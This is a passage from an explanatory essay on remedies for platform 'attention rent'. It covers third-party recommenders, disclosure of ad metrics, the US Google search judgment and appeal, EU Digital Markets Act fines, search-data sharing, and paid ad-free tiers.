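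His argument also slightly overstates the importance of architecture. Craigslist is fully centralised, yet its owners have mostly not exploited its users.

### Somebody else's ranking

A less drastic change would leave the network where it is and let outsiders supply the recommender system. The platform would send candidate posts to a service chosen by the user, which would rank them and send them back. The platform would then lose control over organic ranking, which is the source of its power according to the attention-rent view.

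Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025), in *Decoupled Recommender Systems*, simulated a choice of recommenders for 600 film viewers based on real ratings. A tenth of the viewers liked Westerns, and the researchers exaggerated that taste fourfold. Ten suppliers offered films, one of them only Westerns. With a single recommender for everybody, the Western fans got much less out of the service than other viewers. Adding a second recommender that showed only Westerns, and letting viewers switch once a month, made the fans much better off and hardly affected the other viewers. The mainstream suppliers lost out because the software stopped recommending their films to people who didn't want them.

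The simulation has no ads, and viewers must choose a film every day even if they dislike everything on offer. In one version, mainstream viewers who tried the Western recommender had to pick Westerns, which inflated that supplier's gains. Still, the simulation supports the modest claim that one ranking for everybody serves people with unusual tastes badly, and that a choice of rankings can help them with little harm to others.

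Outsiders have already reordered live feeds, using browser extensions in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and users' satisfaction fell very slightly. A permanent service would see much of what each person reads, and it would need an income. If it took money from the accounts it ranked, it would replace the platform's attention rent with its own.

### Publishing the numbers

O'Reilly and colleagues want the largest platforms to report their attention figures alongside their financial accounts. For a search results page, these might include the ad load, the share of clicks that go to ads, and how far down the page the first organic result appears. An investor or regulator could then see whether profits had risen because the organic results had moved down. Such averages are easy to produce and, unlike a full ranking formula, reveal little that spammers could use.

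A stable average could also hide a rise in ads for Meta's most attached users, because Meta sets ad load separately for each person. A company might also keep the published figure low by, for example, selling endorsements that don't count as ads. And a shopper in a hurry won't read Amazon's quarterly report, so disclosure helps shoppers only if someone else acts on it.

The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable archive of ads and to give researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing at both.

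The most direct test of disclosure concerns Google's search ads. In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to disclose changes to its ad auction. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to report certain kinds of auction changes periodically to the government and a committee of technical experts. For each change, Google must show what it told the public or explain why the public didn't need to know, and the government can challenge a disclosure it finds inadequate. Google can keep its trade secrets, and it doesn't have to report experiments, only the changes that result from them.

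Under these terms, Google would probably have had to report squashing, the adjustment that charged the winner more for the same ad, but it would not have had to report its 2017 test of higher format prices. The order leaves Google free to raise prices. The order could reduce advertisers' confusion about why they are paying more, but they would still have few other places to advertise.

As far as the court record shows, none of this has happened yet. On 4 May, the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) said that the committee had three of its five members and that the agreement giving it access to Google's code was still a draft. By 30 July, the two sides were negotiating whether courts could compel the committee's staff to testify and where those staff could work afterwards, according to the department's *Joint Status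 Report* (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since complained to the court that enforcers want measures that go beyond the order.

The appeal could overturn all of it. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports that Google filed its notice on 16 January and asked for the ruling to be put on hold. The government and the states filed theirs on 3 February, seeking stronger remedies. When the US Department of Justice submitted its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October, the appeals court had not yet scheduled a hearing. The order lasts six years, and Mehta expected the committee to take one of them to get started.

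### Favouring your own services

The Digital Markets Act also forbids the platforms it covers from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. This addresses one kind of attention rent, which a company collects by steering people to itself. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in search. It also fined Google €430 million for stopping app developers from freely directing customers to cheaper offers outside its app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The second fine concerns Google's treatment of business customers.

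PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026) goes through the full text of the search decision. The decision covers nine services, including flights, hotels, maps, translation and a solitaire game shown above the links when someone searches for it. For flights or hotels, Google's box lets people filter and compare offers on the results page, while a rival comparison site gets a less prominent listing. Google can comply by giving similar rivals the same prominence or by making its own services less prominent. It can't require rivals to become its business partners first, because that would turn them into suppliers of Google's service.

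When Google objected that there was no evidence of harm to users, suppliers or rival sites, the Commission answered that the law doesn't require any. The European approach removes a serious obstacle, since the FTC lost its case against Meta in the United States partly because it couldn't prove that users were worse off. But it also means that a finding against Google doesn't show that users will gain from the remedy. When Farronato and colleagues modelled moving Amazon's own brands down the page, shoppers were slightly worse off.

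So far the rule has changed little. Google altered its results in March 2024 and told the Commission in each of the next two years that it had changed nothing more. When the Commission fined Google, the breach had lasted about 28 months. The fine was 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent, Alphabet. Further penalties could be larger. The Commission can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover, about €49 million, for each day of delay, though it would need a new decision to do so. Google has been testing new layouts for shopping, hotels and flights, which the Commission calls substantial progress. How the rule applies to Google's AI answers is still under discussion.

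### Helping rivals catch up

People who see enshittification as ordinary pricing would expect a better rival to do more than a rule about layout would. If Google's results are worth 34 to a user and the next best are worth 20, Google can let the value of its results fall by up to 14 before the user leaves. If the rival's results were worth 28, Google could let its own fall by only 6. Search engines improve by learning from what people search for and click on, so authorities in the United States and Europe have ordered Google to share some of that data with rivals.

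In Europe, rules adopted in July 2026 require Google to give anonymised search data to eligible rival search engines and to AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). The rivals will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google had wanted to filter out more than 90% of the unique queries but lost (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Small search engines most need data on rare searches, because they see so few of them, but rare searches are also the most likely to identify somebody. When AOL released 20 million supposedly anonymous searches in 2006, reporters soon identified one of the users, a widow in Georgia, from her searches.

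Licensing begins in January 2027. Rivals must pass outside audits before they can have the data, but DuckDuckGo, a likely customer, complains that nobody will audit the cost and filtering figures Google reports about itself (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). The objection is reasonable, since those figures affect what rivals pay and how much data they get.

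The American order requires something similar and also lets approved rivals use Google's search results directly. They can do so for at most 40% of their American queries in the first year and a falling share over the next four, so that they have to build their own search engines. In April the government expected the first of them to receive data in late 2026 or early 2027 at the earliest. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) describes the limits he set on Google's contracts as modest. Under those limits, which took effect on 3 February, Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but only in deals that last a year or less.

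### Clearer terms, a paid version, or nothing

Users who wouldn't have joined a platform if they had known its later terms need an enforceable promise. A new platform could, for example, commit to an ad load of no more than 10% for five years, and regulators could treat a broken promise as deception, as they have done with privacy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier settlement over what it had told users about their data. But a company that doesn't yet know its costs would promise very little or nothing, and a cap set for a feed of text might make no sense for video.

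Business customers in the EU already have some protection of this kind. Since 2020, platforms have had to describe the main factors in their rankings and give at least 15 days' notice before changing their terms. But platforms can change how many ads they show, or how much weight their rankings give to revenue, without changing their terms, and notice is of limited use to a seller who has nowhere else to sell.

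A company can also let users choose between paying and seeing ads. Meta did so in Europe, but almost nobody bought the ad-free version. YouTube has done much better. In March 2025 it had 125 million subscribers, including people on free trials, or perhaps one in twenty of its users. The two aren't directly comparable, because YouTube's ads interrupt the video and its subscription includes music.

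The Commission objected to Meta's offer because the only free version required people to accept personalised ads, and in April 2025 it fined the company €200 million. Meta has since agreed to offer a free version that uses less personal data for ads. When it first introduced such a version, in late 2024, users gave up less data but had to watch some ads for several seconds before they could skip them.

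People who oppose intervention can point to how slow it has been. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users after its launch in less time than the American search case took to go from the first complaint to a final judgment, and Mehta cited competition from AI companies as a reason for restraint. Their argument is weaker for Facebook, where a new competitor still has to attract users' friends as well, and weaker still for advertisers who need to reach people searching today.
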